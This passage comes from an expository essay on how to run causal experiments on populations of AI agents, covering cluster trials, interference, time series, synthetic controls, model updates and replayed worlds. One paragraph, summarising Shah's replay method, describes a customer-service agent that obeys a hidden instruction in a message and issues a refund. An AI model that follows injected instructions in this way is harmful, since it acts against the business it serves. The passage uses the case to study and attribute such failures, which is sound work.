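1. A computer generated 100,000 random ways to divide the areas into two sets of twelve.
2. The researchers kept only those in which the sets were similar in age, education, past dengue, population and several other respects. They also divided the city into four zones and required three areas from each zone in each set, so that the treated areas could not all end up together. Only 247 divisions passed.
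3. They picked one at random from a shortlist of 100 of these, at a public meeting.
4. A coin toss decided which set would get the mosquitoes.

The team obtained written agreement from local leaders before anyone knew which areas would be drawn for treatment. They released the mosquitoes as eggs during 2017. Over the following 27 months, a median of 96 per cent of *Aedes aegypti* in the treated areas carried the bacterium.

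The researchers tested people who came to clinics with a fever and found dengue in 67 of 2,905 patients from treated areas (2.3 per cent) and 318 of 3,401 from untreated areas (9.4 per cent). Utarini and colleagues estimated that the mosquitoes reduced dengue by 77 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 65 to 85). They based the interval on the ways the 24 areas could have been assigned, rather than treating the 6,306 patients as independent tests of the mosquitoes. All but one of the treated areas had a smaller share of dengue cases than the untreated areas.

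People and mosquitoes both crossed the borders between treated and untreated areas. In the second year, the researchers found *Wolbachia* mosquitoes at the edges of some untreated areas. They enrolled only patients who had slept in the study area for the ten nights before they fell ill, and asked each where they had spent their time. They then scored each patient's exposure by how common *Wolbachia* was among mosquitoes in those places. If movement between areas had hidden much of the benefit, an analysis based on the scores should have shown a larger effect than the simple comparison of areas, but it did not.

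Spillover through people is harder to rule out. People in treated areas caught dengue less often, so they would have carried less of it to the rest of the city. The exposure scores count only mosquitoes, so they would miss this effect. The untreated areas therefore probably had less dengue than they would have had in a city without any releases, and 77 per cent may understate the benefit of treating the whole city. The trial can't show by how much, because it had no distant, unaffected areas for comparison. According to *Impact of randomised wmel Wolbachia deployments on notified dengue cases*, releases have since covered all of Yogyakarta, so no untreated areas remain.

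A treatment that does not sustain itself is easier to contain. In Singapore, researchers released only male mosquitoes infected with Wolbachia. When these males mate with wild females, the eggs never hatch, so the releases have to continue. *Impact of Wolbachia-mediated incompatible and sterile insect techniques on dengue incidence* compares eight treated areas with seven untreated ones. The two groups had almost equal rates of dengue before the releases. During the releases, there were 11.3 cases per 100,000 residents in the treated areas and 36.6 in the untreated areas.

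An instruction that agents follow only while it is in force resembles the Singapore males, and a custom that agents teach one another resembles the Yogyakarta mosquitoes. Either could be hard to test among AI agents because they can write to another continent as quickly as to a neighbour, whereas a river slows mosquitoes. The best available groups to compare are probably ones that are already closed off, such as the internal networks of different companies or marketplaces that require a local licence.

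### Treating a different share of each group

Where such groups exist, the simplest design is to treat all the agents in some groups and none in the others. This estimates the effect of treating a whole group, which is usually what a regulator wants to know. The main drawback is a smaller effective sample size, because the number of groups matters much more than the number of agents. NIH, the American government's medical research agency, warns that the extra variation between groups always reduces a trial's ability to detect an effect.

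This design can't show how much of the benefit comes from an agent's own treatment and how much from its neighbours'. Vaccine researchers face the same question, since a vaccine can protect people who never received it. Hudgens and Halloran (2008), in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*, set out a way to answer it by randomising twice. Researchers first assign each group a share of members to treat, and then choose at random which members of the group to treat. In the earlier example, a trial with three levels of treatment might find these rates of cooperation:

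| Share of the group treated | Treated agents | Untreated agents | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 60% | 54% | 57% |
| All | 65% | – | 65% |

The direct effect is the difference between treated and untreated agents in half-treated groups, 60 − 54 = 6 points. The indirect effect is the difference between untreated agents in half-treated groups and those in untreated groups, 54 − 50 = 4 points. The total effect is their sum, 10 points. The overall effect of treating half of a group, averaged over everyone in it, is 57 − 50 = 7 points, and the effect of treating the whole group is 15 points.

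Getting this detail leaves fewer groups at each level of treatment. Dividing 24 areas among three levels, for example, leaves only eight at each. The method also assumes partial interference, which *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* describes as a world in which people meet others in their own group and never anyone from another. The Yogyakarta areas did not quite satisfy this assumption, and most populations of agents would be much further from satisfying it. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* points out that if each person's group consists of the people closest to them in a network, the groups overlap and the design may be impossible to carry out. A network made up of separate pieces avoids the overlap, but researchers may need several study sites to find enough pieces.

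### Cutting up a network

Many networks have no closed groups, only regions with more connections inside than outside. Ugander and colleagues proposed a method for such networks. It first defines when an agent's situation is close enough to what it would be if everyone were treated. The simplest definition requires that the agent and all its contacts receive the treatment.

If a coin toss decides the treatment of each agent separately, almost none will qualify. An agent with d contacts has this chance:

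(1/2)^(d + 1)

If each agent has ten contacts and half the population is treated at random, the chance that an agent and all its contacts are treated is 1 in 2,048. A population of a million agents would therefore contain only about 490 who are treated along with all their contacts, and another 490 who are untreated along with all of theirs. The remaining 999,000 would be in groups that mix treated and untreated agents.

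Ugander and colleagues therefore divide the network into clusters of closely connected agents and toss one coin per cluster. The chance then depends on s, the number of clusters that contain the agent or any of its contacts:

(1/2)^s

An agent whose contacts lie in its own cluster and one other has a 1 in 4 chance of qualifying. Agents in the middle of a cluster qualify more often than those on the edge, so the method divides each agent's result by its chance of qualifying. An agent with a 1 in 4 chance counts four times, and one with a 1 in 32 chance counts 32 times. If the estimate depends heavily on a few agents with such low chances, it will vary greatly from one set of coin tosses to the next.

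Cluster size also affects the variance of the estimate. Ugander and colleagues analysed a ring in which each agent deals only with its two neighbours. By their formulas, tossing one coin for every three adjacent agents reduces the variance by about 36 per cent compared with a coin for each agent, while one coin for every 20 increases it by about 63 per cent because there are so few coins. The best cluster in the ring is about as big as one agent's neighbourhood. *Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization* (2020) develops the method by also drawing the clusters at random, so an agent at the edge of a cluster in one draw can be in the middle of one in another.

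The result estimates the difference between treating everyone and treating no one, but only if the definition of exposure is right. If agents also respond to their contacts' contacts, some of those counted as fully treated were not, and the estimate will be biased. A looser definition, such as requiring only 80 per cent of an agent's contacts to be treated, makes many more agents usable and the estimate less variable, but it adds bias. The method also works best when the number of agents within reach does not grow too quickly with each step through the network, and in agent networks it may often grow too quickly. A popular payment agent that deals with members of 50 clusters, for example, would have less than a one in a quadrillion chance of counting as fully treated.

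### When every agent shares one market

All of these methods need some agents that the treatment barely reaches, and a single market may have none. Suppose a regulator limits how fast half of the trading agents on an exchange can sell. If the limit changes the price, it changes it for the other half too. During the crash of May 2010, no E-mini trader could have served as a control for the effect of the fund company's selling, however the traders were grouped, because they all faced the same falling price.

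A densely connected network has the same difficulty. Ugander and colleagues note that, at worst, every possible assignment of the treatment could produce a different outcome for every agent. Even 20 agents have more than a million possible assignments. In that case, researchers could learn what happens when everyone is treated only by treating everyone. In practice, many effects fade after one or two links in the network, and a trial can then give a useful answer despite some interference. But researchers have to know that the effect fades before they can rely on this, and a trial in one tightly connected network gives them little chance to find out.

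A trial can fail even when the agents never meet, if both groups use the same model provider. If the provider trains its next model on conversations from both groups, the controls may pick up the treated agents' habits with the update. If the treatment is a change the provider makes to the model for all its customers at once, there is no control group.

If the treated agents run on one provider's model and the control agents on another's, a change in either model can look like an effect of the treatment. Hurlbert describes the same problem with fish tanks, where all the treated tanks share one pump and all the untreated tanks share another, so a single broken pump looks like a treatment effect. He would accept a single pump shared by all the tanks, because a breakdown would then affect both groups equally. By the same reasoning, treated and control agents should all run on the same model,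 or each group should include several models. Using one model makes a sudden change in its behaviour less likely to create a false difference, but the trial then can't show how agents on other models would respond to the treatment. If all the agents share a market or a provider, the whole population is one unit, and researchers have to follow it over time or build separate populations to compare with it.

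## What can be learned from a single population watched over time?

When a whole population is one unit, researchers can compare it with its own past, as in Holland's light-switch example. But a population of agents is usually already changing when a new rule takes effect, so researchers need to estimate how it would have changed without the rule. They can extend its earlier trend, switch the rule on and off, introduce the rule in different places at different times, or build a comparison from other populations.

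### Extending the old trend

An interrupted time series is a run of regular measurements with a change at a known date. Researchers fit a line to the measurements from before the change, extend it past that date, and take the gap between the extended line and the later measurements as the effect. The usual regression allows for a change in both level and slope:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Xₜ + β₃(t − t₀)Xₜ + error

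Yₜ is the outcome at time t, t₀ is the date of the change, and Xₜ is 0 before that date and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the slope before the change, β₂ is the immediate jump, and β₃ is the change in slope. Some versions have β₃tXₜ as the last term, which fits the same lines, but β₂ is then no longer the immediate jump. *Effects of the expansion of integrated maternal‐fetal intensive care centers*, a study of Korean hospitals, avoids this by counting time from the change, as the formula here does.

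Suppose complaints in a marketplace for agents start at 20 per 1,000 deals and rise by 0.5 a week, reaching 30 after 20 weeks. A new rule then cuts them immediately to 24, and afterward they rise by only 0.2 a week. The immediate change, β₂, is −6, and the change in slope, β₃, is −0.3. Ten weeks after the rule, there are 26 complaints per 1,000 deals instead of the 35 the old trend would have given, so the rule has removed 9. Comparing the average before the rule with the average after it would give about 25 both times and lead to the wrong conclusion that the rule did nothing.

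In *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) examine monthly hospital admissions for acute heart trouble in Italy, which banned smoking in public places on 10 January 2005. The data cover 36 months before the ban and 23 months from its start. The acute effects of smoke wear off quickly, so they expected a drop in the level of admissions without a change in slope. Admissions fell by about 11 per cent, and adjusting for the seasons made little difference.

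The method assumes that the old trend would have continued, which nobody can check. Slow changes, such as an ageing population, are mostly part of the trend already. But anything else that happens at about the same time as the event being studied can distort the result, including a change in how people record the outcome. Italian hospitals, for example, had been gradually adopting a new blood test for heart attacks since 2000. Lopez Bernal and colleagues also advise choosing the expected shape of the effect before looking at the data, because a researcher who tries jumps, slopes and delays until one fits will often find an effect in random fluctuations.

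Neighbouring measurements also tend to be alike, which reduces the information they carry, much as it does for agents on one platform. If each day's figure has a correlation of ρ with the day before, and this fades steadily over longer gaps, n days are worth roughly this many independent ones:

n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With a ρ of 0.8, sixty days carry about as much information as seven independent days.

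### Six changes to Moltbook's instructions

Moltbook's agents repeatedly download a checklist from the site and follow it, so a change to the checklist can reach most of them within hours. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found 41 dated copies of the checklist and two related instruction files in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They identified six changes from these copies and generally compared the week before each change with the week after.

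| Date (2026) | Change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day | None visible |
| 5 February | Agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Typical wait for a first comment rises from 36 to 51 seconds |
| 8 February | Limits on what new agents can do in their first 24 hours | First-day actions fall by 88% |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum | Such posts fall by 83% |
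| 25 February | Puzzle to solve before a post becomes visible; looser rules on following other agents | Posts rise by 160%; share flagged as spam rises by 87% |
| About 1 March | Redesigned checklist | Posts fall by 48% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that hard limits change agents' behaviour at once, while general advice has no effect until it becomes a step in the checklist. This is plausible, but they compared averages without fitting a trend, and the six changes came so close together that none has an undisturbed week both before and after it. The limit on comments began on the day of the security breach that took the site offline.

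The flood of token posts also distorts several of the comparisons, because it peaked on 9 February, in the week after both the 5 and 8 February changes and the week before the 14 February change.

After agents began checking the site more often, the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1 to 32.0 per cent. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that posts had multiplied faster than agents could comment on them. But Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, found that only 8.2 per cent of token posts received a comment. If there were no token posts in the first week and they made up 71 per cent of posts in the second, the rate would have fallen from 90 to 32 per cent even if agents treated non-token posts as before.

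The effect of the limits on new agents is similarly hard to measure, because the agents that joined afterwards were probably a different mix from those that joined before. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 24,478 newcomers in the week before the limits and 68,629 in the week after. Ayan found that 73,750 agents made their first post on 9 February alone, and that nearly two-thirds of all the agents that ever posted published nothing but token operations. Suppose newcomers used to average 33 actions on their first day, and 90 per cent of the next week's newcomers publish only four token posts each. If the other 10 per cent behave as newcomers did before, the average falls to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 33 = 6.9, a drop of 79 per cent without any limit.

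It is also unclear how strictly the site enforced the limits. The rule allowed new agents three posts in their first 24 hours, but after it came in they averaged 3.57 on their first day of posting. Some may have registered more than a day before they first posted, in which case the limit no longer applied to them.

On 25 February the site introduced the puzzle and relaxed the rules on following at the same time, so nobody can say which change, if either, led to more posts and spam. Zerhoudi and colleagues think the last change happened around 1 March, but they split the data at 5 March, when the archive first captured the new checklist, so their "before" period probably includes several days under the new instructions. They had only four days of data after the split, two of them on a weekend.

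### Recounting the cryptocurrency posts

The cryptocurrency rule looks like one of the clearest successes. Such posts in the main forum fell from 24,055 a day to 4,167, a drop of 83 per cent. But their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. Dividing the number by the share gives the total number of posts in the forum:

before: 24,055 / 0.405 ≈ 59,400 a day

after: 4,167 / 0.357 ≈ 11,700 a day

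Total posts therefore fell by about 80 per cent. If cryptocurrency posts had kept their 40.5 per cent share of the smaller total, there would have been about 4,730 a day. The actual figure was 12 per cent lower. Zerhoudi and colleagues mention the decline in total posts when they explain why the share changed so little, but in their summary they attribute the whole 83 per cent fall in cryptocurrency posts to the rule.

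Another way to allow for the decline is to use the forum's other posts as a control series, meaning an outcome that the rule should not have affected. If cryptocurrency posts had fallen by about 79 per cent, as the other posts did, there would have been about 5,110 a day. The actual figure was 18 per cent below that. The two answers differ because the total in the first calculation includes the cryptocurrency posts.

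*Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026) reports both the amount of spam and its share of use in a comparable case. Base, a network that processes digital-currency transactions, reduced its capacity in June 2025. Over the next 30 days, the capacity used by automated traders' spam fell by 34 per cent and other use fell by 24 per cent, so spam's share fell only from 37 to 34 per cent. A reader given all these figures is unlikely to think that the change mainly affected spam.

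Even a drop of 12 or 18 per cent on Moltbook may not have been caused by the rule. The token flood peaked in the week before the rule and would probably have receded anyway, since each token had a maximum supply. A few people may also have been responsible for many of the posts. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found the same token post 2,411 times under 136 agent names. If one person stopped a script that week, it would look as if many agents had obeyed the rule. Agents that did obey could have moved their posts to another forum, because the rule covered only the main one.

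The counts are uncertain. *Agents in the Wild* found a cryptocurrency keyword in 55.5 per cent of posts, but one of the keywords was "MOLT", which is part of the site's name. Zerhoudi and colleagues classed 64.1 per cent of the main forum's posts over the whole period as automated token operations. That is higher than any weekly share they give for cryptocurrency posts, so they probably used more than one definition. Their data also seem to be missing many posts from the peak. They describe a surge to 148,897 posts a day on 11 and 12 February, less than half the 371,221 that Ayan counted for 9 February.

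The share of cryptocurrency posts had fallen to 15.1 per cent by the week before 25 February, so the rule may have worked slowly. In the regression, a slow effect would appear as a change of slope rather than a jump. But the end of the token flood could have produced the same decline, and the share rose to 53.1 per cent in the week after 25 February.

A small effect would fit the researchers' general argument. The rule was a written request in a reference file that agents not post certain things, and the researchers describe nothing that would have blocked a post that broke it. They say agents tend to ignore such requests.

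The study has stronger evidence about the effect of the puzzle. The share of posts waiting for verification rose from 28.7 to 66.8 per cent after 25 February, and it is hard to think of a cause other than the new verification step. Without the dated copies of the instructions, nobody could have known what the agents were responding to. The evidence that agents do whatever the checklist includes is weaker. The new checklist made replying to comments on an agent's own posts its top priority, yet the share of discussions in which the author took part went from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent. Four days may have been too short for a change to appear.

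### Switching a rule on and off

Researchers can test a rule on a single population by applying it to everyone in some weeks and suspending it in others, choosing the weeks at random. If they introduced the rule only once, a fall in complaints could be due to something else that happened at the same time. If complaints fall each time the rule is on and rise again each time it is off, that explanation is less likely, because the other cause would have to follow the same schedule. If the rule applies in four of eight weeks, there are 70 ways to choose those weeks. If the rule had no effect, the chance that the chosen weeks would be the four with the fewest complaints is 1 in 70, or about 1.4 per cent.

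This design assumes that the effect starts and stops quickly. Suppose a rule would eventually raise cooperation from 50 to 60 per cent, but cooperation moves only half of the remaining distance each week after the rule starts or stops. If the rule alternates weekly, cooperation settles into a cycle between 53.3 and 56.7 per cent, and the researcher measures an effect of 3.3 points instead of 10. Four-week periods would give 8.8 points if the researcher used only the last measurement in each. But 24 weeks would then provide only six periods, which allow just 20 possible schedules with three periods on and three off.

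Longer periods do not help if the effect never wears off. Agents that have learned to demand references from new partners may keep doing so after the rule lapses, as the *Wolbachia* mosquitoes in Yogyakarta kept spreading their bacterium after the releases ended. Switching a rule on and off therefore suits temporary changes, such as a fee or a speed limit, much better than changes that alter customs or memories. Agents that know the timetable could also postpone their deals until the rule is off, which would exaggerate its effect.

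### Introducing a rule in stages

Even a rule that cannot be withdrawn can start at different times in different places. Suppose five separate marketplaces will all adopt it, one a month, in random order. Those still waiting serve as controls for those that have started, and an event that affects all five in March could not have caused improvements that begin in the month each marketplace adopts the rule. There are 120 possible orders, so a pattern that fits only the actual order would arise by luck less than 1 per cent of the time.

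The marketplaces must be separate enough that the rule in one doesn't affect the others, which is the problem of interference again. Agents in marketplaces still waiting for the rule must not change their behaviour in anticipation. The order should be random, or at least unrelated to the outcome. If the worst marketplace gets the rule first, it may improve simply because an unusually bad month rarely lasts.

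Comparisons with places that already have the rule can mislead when its effect grows over time. Suppose the rule raises cooperation by 5 points after one month and by 15 points after two. Marketplace A adopts it at the start of January and marketplace B at the start of February. During February, B gains 5 points and A gains another 10. An analyst who uses A as the control will conclude that the rule made B worse by 5 points, although it helped both. Only marketplaces that have not yet adopted the rule are safe controls, and there are fewer of them every month.

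Moltbook could easily have used this design. Its server sends each agent the current checklist, so it could have sent a new version to a random tenth of the agents each day and recorded which agents received it. The agents read one another's posts, so the new version could also have influenced agents that didn't receive it. But the token flood would have distorted a comparison between the two groups much less than a comparison of one week with the next.

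### One lake and its neighbour

Sometimes researchers can alter only one system and have only one similar system to compare it with. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes such an experiment in two neighbouring lakes, Peter and Paul. Small plankton-eating fish dominated Peter Lake, while largemouth bass, which eat small fish, dominated Paul Lake. Peter Lake had 39 adult bass at the start. The researchers added 42 bass to it in 2008 and 2009 and left Paul Lake alone. The bass bred, the small fish dwindled, and by August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of plankton.

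The researchers wanted to know whether such a shift gives any warning. In theory, a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from disturbances, so their effects pile up. If a share ρ of each day's deviation from normal remains the next day, and new daily disturbances have variance σ², the variance of the whole series is:

σ² / (1 − ρ²)

If a population carries a fraction ρ of each deviation from its average into the next measurement, and random disturbances with variance σ² are added at each step, the population's variance settles at σ²/(1 − ρ²). This is about 1.3 times σ² when ρ is 0.5 and about 10 times σ² when ρ is 0.95, although the disturbances are no larger. Instruments in Peter Lake and a comparison lake, Paul Lake, measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. In Peter Lake, the swings in chlorophyll became larger and slower more than a year before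 the shift in the lake's food web was complete.

Paul Lake had the same weather, and its chlorophyll showed no such pattern, so a hot summer or heavy rain probably didn't cause the swings in Peter Lake. An event that happened only in Peter Lake could still have caused them. By Hurlbert's standard, one treated and one untreated lake count as a single pair, however many measurements the instruments take.

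The experiment is still more convincing than most comparisons of two places. The researchers decided when to add the bass, so the timing was not a response to something already happening in the lake. They also used earlier experiments and a computer model to predict how changes would spread from the fish to the plankton to the algae, and the lake broadly followed that sequence. An unrelated event could easily have changed one of these, but it is much less likely to have produced the whole sequence. The result is good evidence of what the bass did to Peter Lake, but much weaker evidence of how often other lakes, let alone other kinds of system, would give the same warning.

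Carpenter and colleagues pushed the lake slowly and measured it often, which made conditions ideal for seeing a warning. They note that the signals may fail when something drives a system past a threshold too fast, a serious limitation for agents that can change their behaviour in an afternoon. They also did not test whether acting on the warning could have stopped the shift. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter says such shifts "tend to be hard to reverse". If the same is true of a population of agents, switching a rule on and off even once could do lasting damage.

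### Building a comparison from several places

Most populations don't have a neighbour as suitable as Paul Lake. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) dealt with this by combining several imperfect comparisons into one, a method called synthetic control. They studied Proposition 99, a Californian law that took effect in January 1989 and added a tax of 25 cents to each pack of cigarettes, along with other measures against smoking. No single state had smoked quite as California had, so they built a "synthetic California" from 38 states without a major tobacco programme of their own:

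synthetic Yₜ = w₁Y₁ₜ + w₂Y₂ₜ + … + w₃₈Y₃₈ₜ

Each Y is one state's cigarette sales per person, and each w is that state's weight. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The researchers chose weights that made the synthetic state match the real one as closely as possible before the law, in sales and in related features such as cigarette prices. According to *Policy Analysis using Synthetic Controls in Continuous-Time* (2021), most methods give the largest weights to Nevada, Utah, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut. The estimated effect is the gap between real and synthetic sales after 1988. *The Bayesian Synthetic Control* (2019) gives the original result as a 25 per cent fall in sales.

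To see whether chance could explain the gap, Abadie and colleagues used a placebo test:

1. Pretend that one of the other states passed the law in 1988.
2. Build a synthetic version of that state and measure the gap after 1988.
3. Repeat this for all 38 states.
4. Rank California's gap among the 39, after allowing for how well each synthetic state matched its real one before the law.

If California ranks first, the p-value (the chance of a result this extreme if the law had no effect) is 1/39, or about 0.026, which is the smallest it can be however large the effect. The calculation also assumes that California was as likely as any other state to pass the law, but California pioneered such laws.

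The direction of the result has held up well, but its size is less certain. *Robust Synthetic Control* (2017) found that California stood out clearly from the placebo states until about 1995, and suggests that the original method may have overestimated the effect. *A L-infinity Norm Synthetic Control Approach* (2025) also found a fall with every method it tried, and likewise suggests that the original estimate may be too large. In *Synthetic Interventions* (2020), however, a check suggested that the paper's own method was unlikely to produce a reliable estimate from these data.

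Part of the difficulty is that conditions in the other states changed too. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) points out that Californians could buy cigarettes in Arizona, Nevada and Oregon, and that ten of the states further away later adopted tobacco policies of their own. Nevada is also one of the main states used to construct synthetic California. If Californians shopped there, they raised its sales and therefore synthetic California's, which made the law look more effective than it was. The later policies elsewhere would have made it look less effective.

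The placebo test becomes nearly useless when there are few comparisons. With J comparison populations, the smallest possible p-value is:

1 / (J + 1)

With four other marketplaces for comparison, the exact placebo test cannot give a p-value below 1/5, and it needs 19 to reach the customary 0.05. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) proposes leaving out two units at a time. In its simulations on the Californian data, this detected effects more often than the exact placebo test without more false alarms. Even this test needs other populations for comparison, which the first large agent society may not have.

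### When the members are replaced during the study

All four designs assume that, without the treatment, the population would have stayed much the same or changed predictably. California's smokers in 1990 were mostly the people who had smoked there in 1988. But developers replace their AI models every few months, and an owner may move an agent to a new model overnight without changing its name, account or history. If the typical agent changes model every four months, a study with six months of data before a new rule and six months after it will cover about three generations of members.

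A change in the mix of models can look like the effect of a rule. Suppose agents on model A cooperate in 50 per cent of their dealings and agents on the newer model B in 60 per cent. When B's share of the population grows from 20 to 70 per cent, average cooperation rises from 52 to 57 per cent, although neither model has changed. If a rule introduced at the same time raises cooperation by 2 points on both models, the average rises to 0.3 × 52 + 0.7 × 62 = 59 per cent. An interrupted time series would attribute the whole 7-point increase to the rule, which caused only 2 points of it.

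The other designs are only partly protected against model updates. Random switching helps if there are many periods, but an update in the middle of a short trial can leave most of the new model's weeks either with the rule or without it. Staggered introduction and synthetic control can cancel out an update that reaches every marketplace equally, much as the comparison with Paul Lake accounted for the weather, but they fail if one marketplace has more agents on the updated model than another. The rule's effect may also differ between models, so an accurate estimate could be out of date by the time anyone publishes it.

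Outsiders could not see when a Moltbook agent's model or instructions changed. Only 1.5 per cent of agents named their model in their profiles, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) notes that the private instructions owners give their agents are also hidden from observers. Some of the shifts that researchers attribute to the site's rules could therefore have come from a model update or from owners rewriting their instructions.

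The most basic remedy is a log of every version change, with its date and the agents it affected. The log should cover changes to instructions, memory and tools as well as the model, since any of these can alter behaviour. In the example, an analyst with such a log could compare agents on each model separately, find a gain of 2 points on both, and weight the two by their original shares. If the update and the rule took effect on different days, the regression could include a separate jump for each. If they took effect on the same day and applied to every agent, no analysis of that population could separate their effects, so it would help if regulators and developers agreed on some weeks without updates around an important change.

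A log cannot show how an entirely new model would have behaved under the old rule. To address this, researchers could keep a random part of the population, say a tenth, on the same model and instructions throughout the study. If these agents also cooperate more when the rule arrives, a change in their own software cannot be the reason. Updates to other agents could still contribute, because the fixed agents deal with them and may respond to their behavior. The fixed group would also become less typical as the rest of the population was updated, and it could continue only while the developer kept the old model available.

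Developers could also release updates in stages, giving the new model to randomly chosen agents or marketplaces first. This experiment would let researchers estimate how much of a change came from the new model and how much from the rule. However, some owners would have to wait for a better model, and updates that fix security flaws should go to everyone immediately.

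## Can repeated or simulated worlds take the place of a control group?

To study how a new rule affects a single population, researchers have to estimate how that population would have developed without it. This would be unnecessary if they could save the whole population and restart it from the same moment. They would run some copies with the rule and some without it, then compare the results. Each run, or world, would count as one unit, as a patient does in a medical trial. Agents within a world could influence one another without biasing the comparison, because nothing in one world could affect another.

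### What replaying a population involves

*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that groups of AI agents are flexible enough to "partially mitigate" the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, Holland's point that nobody can observe the same unit both with and without a treatment. Nobody can restart a human town, but AI agents are easier to copy, so researchers can change their instructions, replay their interactions and approximate what would otherwise have happened.

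Current agents can be copied because of how they learn. Ferrarotti and colleagues explain that a language model's parameters, the numbers set in training, stay fixed while it deals with other agents. Anything it learns from them is in the text it reads before it acts. A researcher can therefore copy an agent by copying the model, that text and any stored memories, and can copy the whole world by also copying the agents' surroundings, such as prices and unanswered messages.

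Even a copy that starts out identical to the original soon develops differently, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. If a market collapses in one copy without the rule and survives in one copy with it, the difference may be due to the rule or to chance. Ferrarotti and colleagues note this difficulty and add that agents' influence on one another makes it hard to trace an outcome to any one agent.

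The randomness is hard to turn off. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that models on a provider's servers give varying answers even at the setting meant to make them most predictable, partly because the servers process requests in batches of different sizes. A model running alone on a local computer can repeat a run exactly if the researcher fixes its random numbers. But once the researcher changes a message, the agents are reading different text, and the two runs can again differ by chance. Shah's software therefore reruns an agent many times from the altered step and compares how often each outcome occurs.

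In Shah's example, a customer-service agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Suppose redoing either the look-up or the decision leads to a refund in 40 per cent of reruns, while redoing any later step always leads to one. The look-up seems to matter only because the decision is redone after it. Shah's rule is to blame the last step at which a new attempt can still change the outcome, which here is the decision.

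Blame is harder to assign when a failure needs two mistakes. Suppose a bad payment requires approval from two agents, both gave it, and each would give it again in 30 per cent of reruns. Rerunning both cuts the chance of the payment from 100 to 9 per cent, a fall of 91 points. Rerunning either agent alone cuts it to 30 per cent, a fall of 70 points, and two falls of 70 add up to far more than 91. Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each agent's contribution over the cases where the other is fixed and where the other is rerun:

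(70 + 21) / 2 = 45.5 points each

In an artificial test with the same probabilities, for two steps by a single agent, the software's estimates were 44 and 45 points.

Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools, and the method does not cover tools with real effects. A population of agents that spends people's money or writes to them is hard to replay for the same reason, because those people would remember what the agents did. The agents' owners would also have to hand over private memories and instructions. Researchers are therefore more likely to replay artificial populations than real ones.

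### One music market, eight histories

Two experiments on a music website show how much can change when people run the same society more than once. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered a total of 14,341 participants 48 songs by unknown bands to hear, rate and download. In each experiment, about 20 per cent of participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the rest to eight worlds of about 700 people each, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads.

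Different songs succeeded in different worlds. In an interview carried by KWIT (2014), Salganik said that "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, because songs that were popular among people who chose alone rarely did badly and songs that were unpopular among them rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its market share across all pairs of worlds (28 pairs for eight worlds). If a song had 10, 4 and 1 per cent of downloads in three worlds, the differences would be 6, 9 and 3 points, for an unpredictability of 6 points. In both experiments, the worlds with visible download counts differed from one another more than random halves of the group that chose alone did.

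The first experiment showed the songs in random order, and the second ranked them by downloads. Results were more unequal and more unpredictable in the second. This comparison is weaker than the one within each experiment, because participants were not randomly assigned to one experiment or the other. Women and girls made up 36 per cent of participants in the first and 74 per cent in the second, although Salganik and colleagues doubt that this had a substantial effect.

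Anyone who saw only the world in which "Lockdown" won could easily have concluded that it won because of its tune. More visitors to that world would probably not have corrected the mistake, since the differences between worlds had become fairly stable before the experiment ended. The group that chose alone needed only one world, because its members' choices were independent. Where people could see what others had chosen, their choices influenced one another, so 700 people in one world provided only one observation of how the songs could rank.

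AI agents may not be so unpredictable, since large groups in the naming game often settled on the same word in almost every run. But researchers can find out how much luck matters only by running several worlds under identical conditions before they change anything.

### Restarting bacteria from the freezer

In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single genetic type. *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015) describes the routine. Every day researchers move 1 per cent of each culture to fresh liquid, and every 75 days, or 500 generations, they freeze the remainder. The twelve flasks are separate worlds with the same start, and the freezer holds saved copies of each.

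The liquid contains glucose, which the bacteria eat, and citrate, which they originally could not. After 15 years, one population evolved the ability to use citrate. According to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018), it was still the only one after 30 years. A researcher with only one flask might have thought the change inevitable or impossible, depending on which flask it was.

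One of the twelve populations evolved the ability to use citrate, but that result alone does not explain why it was that one. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that biologists use "contingency" to mean either an unlikely event or an event that depends on an earlier one. The population might have been lucky, or an earlier mutation might have made citrate use easier to evolve.

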